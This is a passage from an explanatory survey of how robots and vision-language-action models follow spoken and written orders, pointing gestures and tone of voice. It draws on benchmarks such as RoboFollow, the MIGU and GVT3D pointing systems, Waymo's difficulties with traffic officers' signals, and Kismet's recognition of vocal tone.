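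They had first tried a remedy that needed no training. At every step, they gave the robot four versions of the order and had it carry out the most typical of the four resulting actions. This works well for language models answering questions, where errors in separate attempts tend to cancel out. Here, three of the four versions were unfamiliar to the robot, and the resulting errors didn't cancel. Success was 16.8 points lower than with the original order alone.

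Newer models still vary a lot in how well they handle paraphrased orders. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (September 2026), scores on the LIBERO-Para orders ranged from 51.16% to 82.24%. The model that best handled the changes in LIBERO-Plus, most of which are visual, came only fourth on paraphrases.

### RoboFollow

LIBERO's Goal suite is a good test of whether a robot uses its orders, but it has only ten tasks and one scene. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, published a larger simulated benchmark in September in which every starting scene allows several tasks. They measure this with *scene entropy*, which is the average uncertainty about the task once you know the starting scene. It is the quantity on the right side of Lian and colleagues' inequality, with tasks in place of orders. If $K_s$ tasks share scene $s$, there are $K$ tasks in all, and each has the same number of demonstrations,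 then

$$H_{\text{scene}} = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K} \log_2 K_s$$

A scene with one task contributes nothing, because $\log_2 1 = 0$. RoboFollow has 75 training tasks in six groups of 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4, so

$$H_{\text{scene}} = \frac{64}{75} \times 4 + \frac{7}{75} \times 2.807 + \frac{4}{75} \times 2 = 3.782 \text{ bits}$$

This is as much uncertainty as a choice among about 14 equally likely tasks. LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites score 0. The Goal suite scores $\log_2 10$, or 3.322, and the Long suite scores 0.200, the value the formula gives if only two of its ten tasks share a scene. The four suites average 0.880 bits, which is less uncertainty than a choice between two equally likely tasks.

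RoboFollow has four families of tasks. One is about spatial relations, such as "the block to the right of the red ball", and another is about properties such as color, size and shape. A third specifies the route an object should take and which way it should face at the end. The fourth uses simple logic, such as "not A" or "if A then do B, else do C". Guo and colleagues trained each model on 50 demonstrations of every task and then tested it at four levels.

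| Level | Objects | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | As in training | As in training | "Pick up the block to the right of the red ball" |
| L1 | Moved | As in training | The same order, after the red and green balls have changed places |
| L2 | As in training | New combination of familiar words | "The block to the left of the red cylinder" |
| L3 | Moved | New combination of familiar words | "The block to the right of the green ball", in a changed layout |

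The robot had practiced the movements required at every level, so unfamiliar movements don't explain failures at L1, L2 or L3. Each attempt also gets two scores, to help separate misunderstanding from poor execution. The *intent score* measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or route, and the *execution score* measures whether it completes each part of the job. A robot that reaches for the correct block and drops it gets credit for intent. For full marks, it must also stop when the job is done, since the final stage is worth 20% of the score.

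Guo and colleagues tested seven VLAs and two *world action models*, Motus and FAST-WAM, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The first two columns of scores are averages over all four families and all four levels. The last two columns give intent scores for spatial orders only.

| Model | Intent | Execution | Spatial intent, trained layout (L0) | Spatial intent, objects moved (L1) |
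|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 55.7 | 53.0 | 99.1 | 45.5 |
| ACoT-VLA | 53.5 | 49.3 | 100.0 | 8.7 |
| $\pi_0$ | 48.4 | 44.9 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
| FAST-WAM | 39.3 | 35.2 | 83.1 | 0.0 |
| Motus | 36.8 | 30.8 | 73.4 | 11.3 |
| Lingbot-VLA | 35.2 | 32.5 | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 34.3 | 30.9 | 76.7 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 32.7 | 25.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with an empty order | 12.3 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 0.5 |

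Every model's execution score is within about 7 points of its intent score, so the robots lost far more points by going for the wrong thing than by handling the right thing badly. $\pi_{0.5}$ did best overall, but its intent score on spatial orders fell from 99.1 to 45.5 when the objects moved. Six of the nine models scored zero on that test. A robot that guessed among the blocks would have been right occasionally, so these models were probably reaching for where the correct block had been in training. OpenVLA-OFT's zero is weak evidence of this, because it had barely learned the tasks.

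$\pi_{0.5}$ did respond to language, since its spatial intent score in the trained layout fell from 99.1 to 16.0 when the order was empty. But it apparently used the order as a label for one of the tasks it had practiced, without working out what "to the right of the red ball" referred to in the scene. A robot like this passes a test that removes the order or replaces it with another familiar one, but fails when the same words should lead it somewhere new.

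New combinations of familiar words were also hard. On orders about color, size and shape, $\pi_{0.5}$'s intent score fell from 100.0 on the training orders to 32.4 on recombined ones, although the scene was the same. When Guo and colleagues reworded the orders about routes, no model completed more than 2% of the tasks. This low rate is partly due to the test, which treats "pass over the green slab" as another way of saying "avoid passing over the red slab". The two orders are equivalent only under the benchmark's convention for pairing routes.

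Guo and colleagues tried several remedies on the orders about object properties. Training on five wordings of each order instead of one raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s intent score from 72.8 to 79.0 when objects moved, but only from 31.6 to 32.0 on recombined orders. Paraphrases teach a robot that two sentences mean the same thing, which doesn't help much with a sentence that means something new. The researchers also exaggerated the order's effect on each movement, much as $\pi_{0.7}$'s developers do with its performance labels, but the robot became erratic even on familiar tasks. LangForce, a training method that Lian and colleagues designed to stop models from relying on the scene, had raised success in a different simulator from 55.2% to 66.5%. On RoboFollow, it scored 6.3 for intent when objects moved, the same as the model it was meant to improve.

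Within each group of tasks, the objects shifted by only a centimeter or two, so "the block to the right of the red ball" and "the block at this spot" fitted every demonstration equally well. The same problem arises when the cup is always the nearest object. One could therefore object that the training was unfair. More varied layouts might solve the problem, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. But a VLA is built on a VLM so that it shouldn't have to learn what "right of" means from the demonstrations.

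A small trial on a real robot gave a similar result. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at orders from its training and in 6 of 40 at new orders about the same objects. The new orders involved a different mix of picking up and stacking, so some may have been harder to carry out.

Guo and colleagues didn't test $\pi_{0.7}$, which did well on orders that contradicted its training data. They note that its developers trained it on more varied data with fuller descriptions of each task, and reported that it followed instructions better. Those changes make sense given what went wrong with the other models, but the evidence that they worked comes from the developers' own tests. It would be more convincing if $\pi_{0.7}$ also did well at all four levels of RoboFollow.

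### Orders about how to do a job

A robot that has picked the right task may still need to be told how to do it. "Put the carrot on the plate" specifies the task, and "grasp the carrot by its green end" specifies how to carry it out. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether VLAs can use orders about how to do a task. The result matters for any robot in which a reasoning model watches the work and sends advice to a VLA.

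They collected failed attempts by three general VLAs in a simulator. For each failure, a Gemini model watched the video and wrote a hint of one or two sentences about what to do differently. The researchers checked 50 of these hints by hand and found that 44 matched what had actually gone wrong. They then ran each failed attempt again from the same starting position in three ways:

- with no hint, but with different random numbers inside the model, so that its movements varied slightly (a plain retry)
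- with the hint added to the order
- with a reversed hint, which might say "left" where the original said "right", or name the wrong part of the object.

Across 390 failures, a plain retry succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% (50 attempts) for a retry with the correct hint and 11.8% (46 attempts) for a retry with the reversed hint.

The plain retry had an advantage, because the attempts with hints reused the random numbers from the failed run. So the gap between 28.2% and 12.8% doesn't prove that hints did harm. The comparison between correct and reversed hints is fair, since both reused the same numbers, and it shows almost no benefit from the hints' content. Two other VLAs, designed to follow instructions better, rescued 6.8% of their failures with correct hints, 3.4% with reversed hints and 11.2% with a plain retry.

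Live advice didn't help either. Park and colleagues had a VLM monitor the three general VLAs as they worked. When it gave advice only after detecting a failure, average success went from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it gave a new instruction at every check, success fell to 56.5%. Some of this advice was probably wrong, but the hand-checked hints had made so little difference that better advice might not have helped much.

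Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the problem. In a typical collection of robot recordings, one order covers a whole episode, so the words stay the same while the robot reaches, grasps, lifts and places. A model trained on them can't learn that different words should produce different movements within a task. To test this, they had a language model write 272,662 sentences for 43,771 recorded episodes, describing what the robot was doing in each part, such as moving left or closing the gripper. They then trained five VLAs on the recordings with the new sentences added.

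After this training, the robots moved in the hinted direction in about 84% of test episodes, compared with about 53% for models given the same amount of training with the original orders. Chance is 50%. Constant live advice lowered average success by 2.0 points instead of 13.1. Correct hints turned 12.1% of failures into successes, about twice the share in the comparison models, but simply retrying still worked for 14.4%.

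A robot can follow a hint about direction and still fail for some other reason, so Park and colleagues also built three tasks to test specifically whether robots followed the order. In one, an invisible barrier stood on one side of a carrot, and the order told the robot which side to approach from. Every model that moved the carrot passed its gripper over the barrier every time. In the other two, the order specified which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. The models with the new training did no better than chance at either. Most of the sentences added in that training described the direction of movement, and very few mentioned parts of objects.

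So the robots learned roughly the kind of advice that the remedy contained. They might learn more from broader descriptions. The experiments also used only one type of robot arm, in one simulator, on short pick-and-place jobs.

### Where the meaning gets lost

When a robot fails to carry out an order, the fault may lie in the VLM, which reads the words, or in the action part, which produces the movements. Yin and Zhang found a case where the fault was mainly in the action part. They gave a model called VLA-Adapter a paraphrased order and, just before the last stage of its action part, replaced the internal signal with the one the original wording would have produced. Success rose from 60% to 96%. The paraphrase's signal evidently differed enough to disrupt the movements, but it still contained much information about the task. In another test, with ten possible tasks, the movement that a paraphrase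 produced was closest to the movement for the correct task 67.5% of the time. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the figure was 94.1%.

Guo and colleagues found problems in both parts. They asked the VLM inside $\pi_{0.5}$ 20 questions about the objects in a RoboFollow scene, such as their colors and positions. It got only three right, even after training on that scene. Telling ten familiar tasks apart is evidently much easier than describing what is on the table. When the VLM answered correctly, the robot still did the wrong thing in about half the episodes. A stronger VLM, Qwen3-VL, got 19 of the 20 questions right without any training on the scene. But when they built a VLA on it, the robot's intent score was 6.3 once objects moved. Developers can't assume a robot will act on everything its VLM can describe.

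Wulff and Cangelosi traced the effects of their altered orders through the action parts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. They ran each model on a correct order and on an altered one, then copied internal activity from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, to see how much each layer changed the predicted movement. $\pi_{0.5}$ reacted slightly more to changed verbs and GR00T N1.7 more to changed nouns. GR00T N1.7 also reacted about as strongly to a synonym as to the name of an absent object. A robot that understood its orders would react much more to the absent object, since a synonym doesn't change what the order means.

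Copying activity layer by layer is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi relied mostly on a faster approximation and checked it against the full method on some layers. For GR00T N1.7 the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was only 0.089, and the methods gave opposite results on reversed directions, so the details for that model are much less certain. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every prediction with the recorded movement for the original order. This comparison can show that changing "left" to "right" altered the movement, but not that the robot would have gone right. Their orders came from LIBERO's Long suite, where the task can nearly always be inferred from the scene, so the models may use words more elsewhere.

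### What robotics papers have tested

A high success rate doesn't show what language contributed. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, August 2026), an audit by a different group from the one behind RoboFollow, looked for five kinds of evidence in 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language.

| Evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| A traceable route from the words to the robot's behavior | 105 |
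| A test that changed what the words contributed and reported an effect on behavior | 97 |
| A comparison that ruled out the main rival explanation for a claim about language | 85 |
| A check of the language-based information against the actual surroundings | 76 |
| An observed result that led to a revision and changed a later attempt | 30 |

The first row is 105 because the audit left out papers without such a route. The next two rows are better than the failures on LIBERO and RoboFollow might suggest, but a paper counts if even one of its claims qualifies, and a comparison supports only the claim it tests. For example, showing that a robot's written plan affects its movements doesn't show that language explains the robot's overall success. CogACT's developers kept the vision and language part of this VLA fixed and changed only the part that produces actions, and the audit notes that success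 changed substantially. Without that comparison, a reader could easily have credited the improvement to better understanding of the orders.

The percentages also don't describe the whole field, because the group chose papers whose use of language they could trace rather than a representative sample. One author did most of the classifying.

The low figure in the last row matters most for robots that people are supposed to correct during a task. Many systems can notice a mistake and write a new plan, but the plan is useful only if the robot then acts differently. Even the 30 papers that showed a robot acting differently didn't necessarily show it recovering from the mistake, because the new attempt could also fail.

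## Reading pointing and other gestures

Most of the orders in those tests named their objects, but an order like "Put this over there" doesn't, so even a robot that handles written orders perfectly would have to look at the speaker's hands to follow it. A *pointing reference* uses a gesture to pick out an object or a place, usually together with a word such as "this" or "there".

The same pointing gesture can pick out a cup, a shelf or a stain on the counter, depending on what lies in the direction of the finger, so the robot has to use geometry to work out what the person is pointing at.

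A raised palm for "stop" works more like a word than pointing does, because it means the same thing wherever the person is standing. Developers can train a robot to recognize it and similar signals from labeled videos. The signals have to suit the people who will use them. Touching thumb and forefinger in a circle means "OK" in the United States but is an insult in Brazil, and surgeons and aircraft crews have their own signals.

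People also use their hands to show a shape or a movement. Someone might hold their palms 30 centimeters apart and ask for "a bowl about this big", or twist a wrist and say "loosen it like this". No list could cover these gestures, because people make them up as they go. The robot has to work out which part of the gesture matters, for example that the distance between the palms shows the size of the bowl and their height above the floor is irrelevant.

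Pointing is the easiest of these gestures to test, because an experimenter can record which object the person meant and check the robot's answer against it.

### Put-That-There

Combining speech and pointing goes back to a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Put-That-There*, Bolt (1980) describes a user who sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen and wore a small plastic cube on a watchband. Coils in the cube picked up a magnetic field from a nearby transmitter, and a computer used the signal to calculate the wrist's position and direction. The user also wore a microphone connected to a speech recognizer with a vocabulary of up to 120 words.

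Users could create, move and change colored shapes on the screen. When someone said "Create a blue square there", the computer read the pointing direction at the moment the recognizer picked up "there", and drew the square at that spot. Bolt called the word "functionally a 'when'", because it mainly set the time at which the computer read the hand's direction. The user could therefore pause as long as they liked before saying it. "Put that there" needed two readings of the same hand, one at "that" and one at "there".

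Pointing also let people give orders that were hard to put into words. They could move a shape without knowing its name, or send it to an empty part of the screen with no landmark nearby.

Two features made pointing much easier to interpret than it is in a kitchen. A white cross on the screen showed the computer's estimate of where the user was pointing, so people could correct their aim before they spoke. The computer had also drawn every shape itself, so it didn't need to recognize them. A kitchen robot has to find the objects with its cameras, and the person normally can't see the robot's estimate of where they are pointing. The robot could give similar feedback by shining a light on the object it has selected.

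*Put-that-there*, by Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, reports that the MIT project assumed speech recognition would never be fully accurate. The computer could ask the user aloud about anything ambiguous.

### From a hand to a place

A robot without a sensor on the speaker's wrist has to do all of this from camera images.

1. It finds the person and marks the positions of the joints, such as the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingertip. A depth camera, which measures how far away each part of the image is, gives these positions in three dimensions.
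2. It estimates a pointing line from some of those positions.
3. It extends the line into the room and looks for objects or surfaces on it or near it.
4. It matches the gesture in time with a word such as "this" or "there".

The choice of line can greatly change the estimated target. Suppose a person's eyes are 1.6 meters above the floor, their shoulder is at 1.4 meters, and their fingertip is at 1.3 meters, 65 centimeters in front of them. A line from the eye through the fingertip reaches the height of a 90-centimeter counter about 1.5 meters away from the person. A line from the shoulder through the fingertip reaches that height 3.25 meters away, which is beyond the wall in many kitchens.

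People tend to aim by placing the fingertip in their line of sight, so the line from the eye through the fingertip is usually the better guess at the target. If the camera can't see the person's face, or the person points from the hip without looking, the robot can use the line of the forearm or finger instead.

Small errors in the angle turn into large errors in the room. If the line is off by an angle $\theta$, it misses an object at distance $d$ by

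$$\text{miss} = d \tan\theta$$

A 10-degree error in pointing direction misses the target by about 9 centimeters at half a meter, 35 centimeters at 2 meters and 71 centimeters at 4 meters. On a shelf with a mug every 10 centimeters, a 35-centimeter miss lands three or four mugs away from the intended one.

Timing is harder than it was for Bolt, because a person in a kitchen moves their hands for many reasons and often starts to point slightly before saying the matching word. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) describes a robot that accepts a gesture as pointing only if the index finger is fairly straight and the fingertip stays nearly still for three camera observations in a row. The tabletop version also uses a language model to check whether an order contains two pointing references, as "Put this over there" does. If so, the robot works out the object and the destination separately.

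### Combining words with pointing

Suppose a person points at a counter that holds a white mug, a blue mug and a sugar bowl with a handle, and says, "Pass me that mug." From the words alone, the robot gives each mug a probability of 0.45 and the sugar bowl 0.10, since people sometimes use the wrong name. The white mug is 5 degrees off the pointing line, the blue mug 20 degrees and the sugar bowl 8 degrees.

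If pointing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the robot can score how well an object at angle $\theta$ fits the gesture as

$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\theta/10^\circ)^2}$$

It then multiplies this by the probability from the words and divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 1.

| Object | Probability from the words | Angle off the line | Fit with the gesture | Product | Final probability |
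|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug | 0.45 | 5° | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.75 |
| Blue mug | 0.45 | 20° | 0.14 | 0.061 | 0.11 |
| Sugar bowl | 0.10 | 8° | 0.73 | 0.073 | 0.14 |

The two mugs are equally likely based on the words alone. The gesture alone would make the white mug about 51% likely and the sugar bowl about 42%, which is not much more decisive. Together, the words and gesture make the white mug clearly the most likely choice, although the robot would still be wrong one time in four.

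The probability that the person means the white mug depends heavily on how accurate the robot assumes the pointing to be. It rises to 91% with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. With 20 degrees, it falls to 54%, and the blue mug becomes a plausible choice again. The estimate is also too high if the description and the pointing tend to be wrong together, as when someone in a hurry does both badly.

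### How well current systems do it

MIGU, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, uses nearly the same calculation as the mug example. Given the scene and the order, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol draws a box around each object or area the person might mean and gives each one a confidence score. The robot multiplies each score by how well the object or area fits the gesture, then rescales the results. The main difference is that MIGU calculates the pointing error for each spot in the room instead of using a fixed 10 degrees. It bases this on published estimates of how precisely people judge direction (to within about 2.5 degrees) and distance (about 4%), and adds an allowance for mistakes in measuring the hand.

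Lu and colleagues tested MIGU on 100 real scenes in which the words, the pointing or both were ambiguous. The targets were between 20 centimeters and 3 meters away. MIGU picked the right target 83% of the time, and the right target was among its top two choices in 95% of scenes.

They also replaced parts of the system to see what each contributed. When they replaced the pointing calculation with a fixed standard deviation of one radian, or about 57 degrees, which hardly separates one object from another, accuracy fell to 58%. In another version, GPT-5.6 Sol had to answer using a grid laid over the picture instead of drawing its own boxes. Accuracy fell to 40%, below the 51% MIGU achieved with no information from the words, so interpreting the words poorly can reduce accuracy more than ignoring them.

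In *GVT3D*, Shah, Weerakoon and colleagues (November 2026) instead trained one model on words, gestures and three-dimensional scans together, so that it could learn how much weight to give each. Their benchmark has 35,000 examples in 707 scanned rooms, with a computer-generated person pointing in each. The model has to draw a box around the target. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total space the two cover, so a box of the right size can still count if it is off by up to a third of its width. GVT3D scored 66.7%, compared with 58.7% for the best earlier system.

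Both groups measured what happened when they took one of the cues away.

| System | Words and pointing | No pointing | No useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIGU | 83% | 46% | 51% |
| GVT3D | 66.7% | 29.0% | 59.3% |

For GVT3D, the last column shows the result when every description was replaced with "this one". The rows can't be compared with each other because the scenes and scoring differ, but in both rows the two cues together did better than either alone.

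GVT3D's score fell far more without pointing than without a description. This may be due more to the benchmark than to how people communicate. Computer-generated figures probably point more consistently than real people do, and a model trained with a person in every scene may do badly when that person is removed. An older model designed to use only words scored 49.8% on the original versions of these rooms, where the descriptions are about twice as long.

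### Clutter, distance and viewpoint

GVT3D scored 73.3% when the room contained only one object of the kind the person wanted and 65.2% when it contained several. Shah and colleagues also tried a faster version that examined in detail only the objects closest to the pointing line. It ran almost three times as fast as the earlier system and was slightly more accurate, but it made more mistakes than the full version, mostly in crowded scenes. In those scenes, the object nearest the line was often not the one the person meant, and the faster version could discard the right object before examining it fully.

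Accuracy also fell with distance, from about 70% when the target was within 3.7 meters of the person to 57.3% beyond that. This fits the geometry, since a 10-degree error at 3.7 meters already misses by 65 centimeters.

After training GVT3D further on 80 examples of real people pointing, the team put it on a small wheeled robot and tested it in 30 real scenes. Six volunteers judged 70% of the boxes the model drew to be correct, compared with 56% for the earlier system. In the 16 trips that the robot completed toward a correctly chosen target, it stopped an average of 79 centimeters away. That is close enough for finding a chair, but picking up a mug requires a much more precise location. The benchmark also has no orders about places, so it doesn't test whether the model can handle "over there".

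MIGU can also handle places. In one trial, the robot was holding a cup, and a person pointed to where the cup should go. Based on the gesture alone, the floor and the area around a trash can were likely destinations. GPT-5.6 Sol's common-sense estimate favored a table, and the combined estimate correctly settled on the left side of the table. But if the cup had been broken and the person had wanted it in the trash, the same preference for tables could have overruled an accurate gesture. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model's expectations won't badly distort the evidence from pointing.

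A wheeled humanoid robot attempted eight such tasks three times each. Its planning succeeded in 20 of the 24 trials, and in 22 when it could ask one yes-or-no question first. In one trial, it asked because two bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. An improvement of two trials is encouraging but could easily be luck. The rule for deciding when to ask treats fetching the wrong object as no worse than fetching nothing, which would be a bad assumption if the bottles contained medicine.

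Pointing can be ambiguous from the robot's viewpoint because a flat image leaves out depth. A finger may seem to touch both a cup on the counter and a jar on the shelf behind it. Lu and colleagues found that vision-language models struggled with scenes like this when they had to interpret the pointing from the image without help. Words can depend on viewpoint too, since "the box on the left" may mean the speaker's left or the robot's.

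*Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction* (Islam, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 13,990 short interactions in which 66 people, mostly students, told a robot which object they meant. About three-quarters were recorded in a laboratory and the rest in places such as homes and outdoors. A researcher drove the robot by remote control so that its camera saw people from changing positions, while the participants wore glasses that recorded their own view and where they were looking. Some participants gave instructions from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

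The best model tested drew a box that met the half-overlap standard only 14.7% of the time, and 37.1% when the required overlap was a quarter. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so these scores are a weak guide to how well current ones would do. The paper also proposes an add-on meant to preserve useful details from the image and the words. It raised one model's score on the easier standard from 25.8% to 29.2%, but one version of it cut another model's score from 29.4% to 16.4%.

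After the study, about 97% of the participants said they preferred to combine words with gestures, and nobody preferred gestures alone. Their answers may have been influenced by the researchers, who had encouraged them to use both in some sessions. Still, a robot that interprets only words or only gestures would probably miss part of what most people are trying to tell it.

### Traffic officers and driverless cars

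A robot that misreads a gesture in a kitchen usually just fetches the wrong mug, but some gestures on the road carry legal force. A driver must obey a police officer's raised palm even when the light is green, but doesn't have to obey another driver who waves them through an intersection. A driverless car therefore has to recognize the officer as well as the gesture, and someone impersonating an officer could send it through a red light.

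Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its cars can respond to traffic officers' hand signals. *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that an independent evaluation found they could do so and could also detect emergency vehicles. *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop* describes a video of one car that seemed unable to interpret an officer's directions. Waymo said afterwards that it uses machine learning to teach its cars these signals. By its account, the car pulled over as the officer wanted, then turned around and left the blocked lane within 90 seconds. An officer with a road to clear would want a faster response.

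In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the company's milder description, that it wanted to "strengthen" how the cars handle intersections with "manual traffic control". Rivers says the recall covered the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. The fix was a software update that didn't require a garage visit, and one report said Waymo had already installed it.

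The evaluation and the recall don't necessarily contradict each other, because a car can respond correctly to a palm in a test and still get it wrong occasionally over millions of trips. The word "stay" also suggests that a car may stop for the palm but start again too soon. An officer may hold up a palm for two seconds and then turn to deal with the cross traffic, but the order lasts until the officer waves the car on. Software that recognizes the palm in every camera image will still fail if it treats the lowered hand as permission to go. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer. Waiting is safer, though a car that waits too long will block the road.

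Another failure that month involved patrol cars rather than hand signals. On November 6, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. In this maneuver, called a traffic break, police drive slowly ahead of traffic or stop across the lanes. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo edged toward a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car returned to its place in line.

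Hogan writes that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. He could infer what the police wanted from their car weaving across every lane with its lights on, just as a person can understand a twist of the wrist that means "loosen it like this". A car that has learned only a list of official signals can't make that inference. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited the incident, along with three cases of Waymos driving into closed construction zones, when it banned the company's cars from the state's freeways.

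The DMV had already tightened its rules in April. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes several that affect how officers and driverless cars interact.

- An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous.
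- Companies must answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds. An official standing near the car must be able to reach the company's remote staff just as quickly through a two-way voice link.
- Those staff must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders.
- Emergency officials can send a company an electronic message telling its cars to avoid an area.

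According to the Assembly's paper, officers could issue notices from January 1, 2026, but KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* gives the DMV's date as July 1. The notices have no set penalty, unlike the tickets human drivers get.

Apart from the notices, these rules mostly let officials use speech or text when a car doesn't respond to a gesture. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why they need that option. With traffic lights out across the city, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of those calls spent 53 minutes on hold. Thirty seconds is much shorter, but still too slow for an officer directing a busy intersection by hand, who may need to stop one line of cars and release another several times a minute.

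## Reading tone of voice and facial expression

A traffic officer who needs a car to move at once can shout as well as wave. The shout conveys urgency through *prosody*, the pitch, loudness, timing and stress of speech. In the kitchen, a person could say "Put this over there" about a pan in at least three tones of voice.

- If they stress "this", probably while pointing, they are contrasting the pan with something else, such as the one the robot was about to pick up.
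- If they say it loudly and fast, they want the pan moved now, perhaps because the oil is smoking. The robot should put down the plate it is drying.
- If they drawl it while holding a pan of burnt rice and nodding at the guests' table, they are joking, and the robot should leave the rice in the kitchen.

Tone can also decide whether a word expresses approval or prohibition. "Hey" may be a greeting, or it may mean "stop that".

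Interpreting tone of voice and facial expression sometimes depends on *affect*, meaning emotion or attitude as shown in the voice, face or posture. But a robot can often interpret the stress on a word without estimating how the speaker feels, such as when it works out which pan a stressed "this" refers to.

### Kismet

Robots could respond to tone before they could follow much language. Kismet, an expressive robot head at MIT, recognized a speaker's tone without processing the words. Breazeal and Aryananda (2002), in *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, based this system on research by the psychologist Anne Fernald and others into how mothers talk to babies who don't yet know any words. Mothers use similar pitch patterns for the same purposes across several languages.

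| Purpose | Typical sound | Kismet's usual expression in response |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Pitch rises and then falls sharply | Pleased |
| Prohibition | Low, loud and in short bursts | Sad |
| Getting attention | Rising pitch | Interested |
| Comfort | Quiet, with smoothly falling pitch | Content |

Two women who often worked with Kismet supplied 726 recordings of these four kinds of speech and of neutral speech. The software measured pitch and loudness, then classified each recording in stages. It used loudness to separate comfort and quiet neutral speech from the rest. It identified prohibition by the average pitch and by how much the pitch and loudness varied. In the last stage, it checked for a sharp rise and fall in pitch to tell approval from a call for attention. This was the hardest distinction, and the software got it right only 70.5% of the time.

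The whole system correctly classified 81.9% of 371 new recordings of the same two women, including 78 of 80 prohibitions. Five other women then spoke to Kismet in five languages. The system recognized 20 of their 23 strong prohibitions but only 18 of 56 milder ones. It classed most of the others as neutral and none as approval. Breazeal and Aryananda considered these errors acceptable because, when a robot is learning from praise and scolding, missing a scolding does less harm than mistaking it for praise. A kitchen robot that missed two-thirds of mild warnings, however, would be dangerous.

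Kismet's face partly made up for these errors. The women watched it to judge whether the robot had understood, and repeated themselves, often in a more exaggerated tone, until its expression changed. But the method relied on people talking to the robot as they would to a baby. Kismet's designers had encouraged this by making it look like one, and people are less likely to talk that way to an industrial arm.

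### Transcribing speech or using the sound directly

Designers have to decide whether tone of voice should reach the robot's main model. A speech recognizer can transcribe the words and pass only the text to the model. Alternatively, an encoder can turn the sound into numbers that go straight into the model, so that pitch, loudness and timing can influence what the robot does.

*Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a task where only tone matters. A simulated robot lifts one of two identical bottles, and a voice responds with either "Yes!", meaning this is the right one, or "Yes?", meaning the robot should switch. Each system had 100 attempts.

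| What the robot received | Success |
|---|---|
| No sound | 48% |
| A transcript | 70% |
| A picture of the sound's loudness over time | 73% |
| The sound itself | 89% |

The first three rows show versions of the same model, $\pi_{0.5}$, while the last shows HEAR, which Nie and colleagues designed for tasks involving sound. So the 19-point gap between the sound and the transcript may not all be due to tone. Using the transcript worked better than using no sound, possibly because speech recognizers add punctuation, and a question mark preserves a little of the tone. The task also used only one word, which the robots had trained on.

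Using the sound directly can also save time. In *Late Breaking Results*, Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that takes speech and compared it with the ordinary model working from transcripts.

| | Transcript | Direct speech |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the robot starts to move | 324 ms | 109 ms |
| Success on LIBERO's Spatial suite | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| Success on LIBERO's Object suite | 95.0% | 86.0% |

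The direct version started about a fifth of a second sooner but failed more than twice as often. Lian and colleagues found that a model can do well on these suites without any orders, so speech may have caused some of the direct version's failures by disrupting movements that the camera images alone could have guided.

A robot that receives audio directly may still ignore tone. Nan and colleagues first trained their model to respond to each spoken order as the original model responded to the same order in writing. Written orders have no tone of voice, so this training doesn't teach the model to preserve tone and may teach it to discard it.

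A robot that works from plain transcripts will treat all three versions of "Put this over there" alike, but its developers can read the transcript to see what words it received. A robot that takes in audio directly may leave no transcript to check, and an unfamiliar voice can directly affect its movements. When Nan and colleagues tried a simpler way of adding speech to the model, success on the Object suite fell from 69% with familiar voices to 38% with new accents. With their final design, success fell by only about one percentage point.

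The sound of a voice can also show who is speaking. *VLAS* (2025) describes a robot model that takes raw speech and uses the speaker's voiceprint to look up information about that person. This could help with an order such as "get my medicine" when the drawer holds two people's pills.

Neither design makes a robot react instantly to an urgent shout. The physical robot that Nie and colleagues used carried out its movements in batches of about 2.1 seconds and couldn't change course mid-batch. Saving a fifth of a second on speech matters little if the robot can then take up to two seconds to respond to "Stop!", so a robot near people needs a separate way to interrupt its movements.

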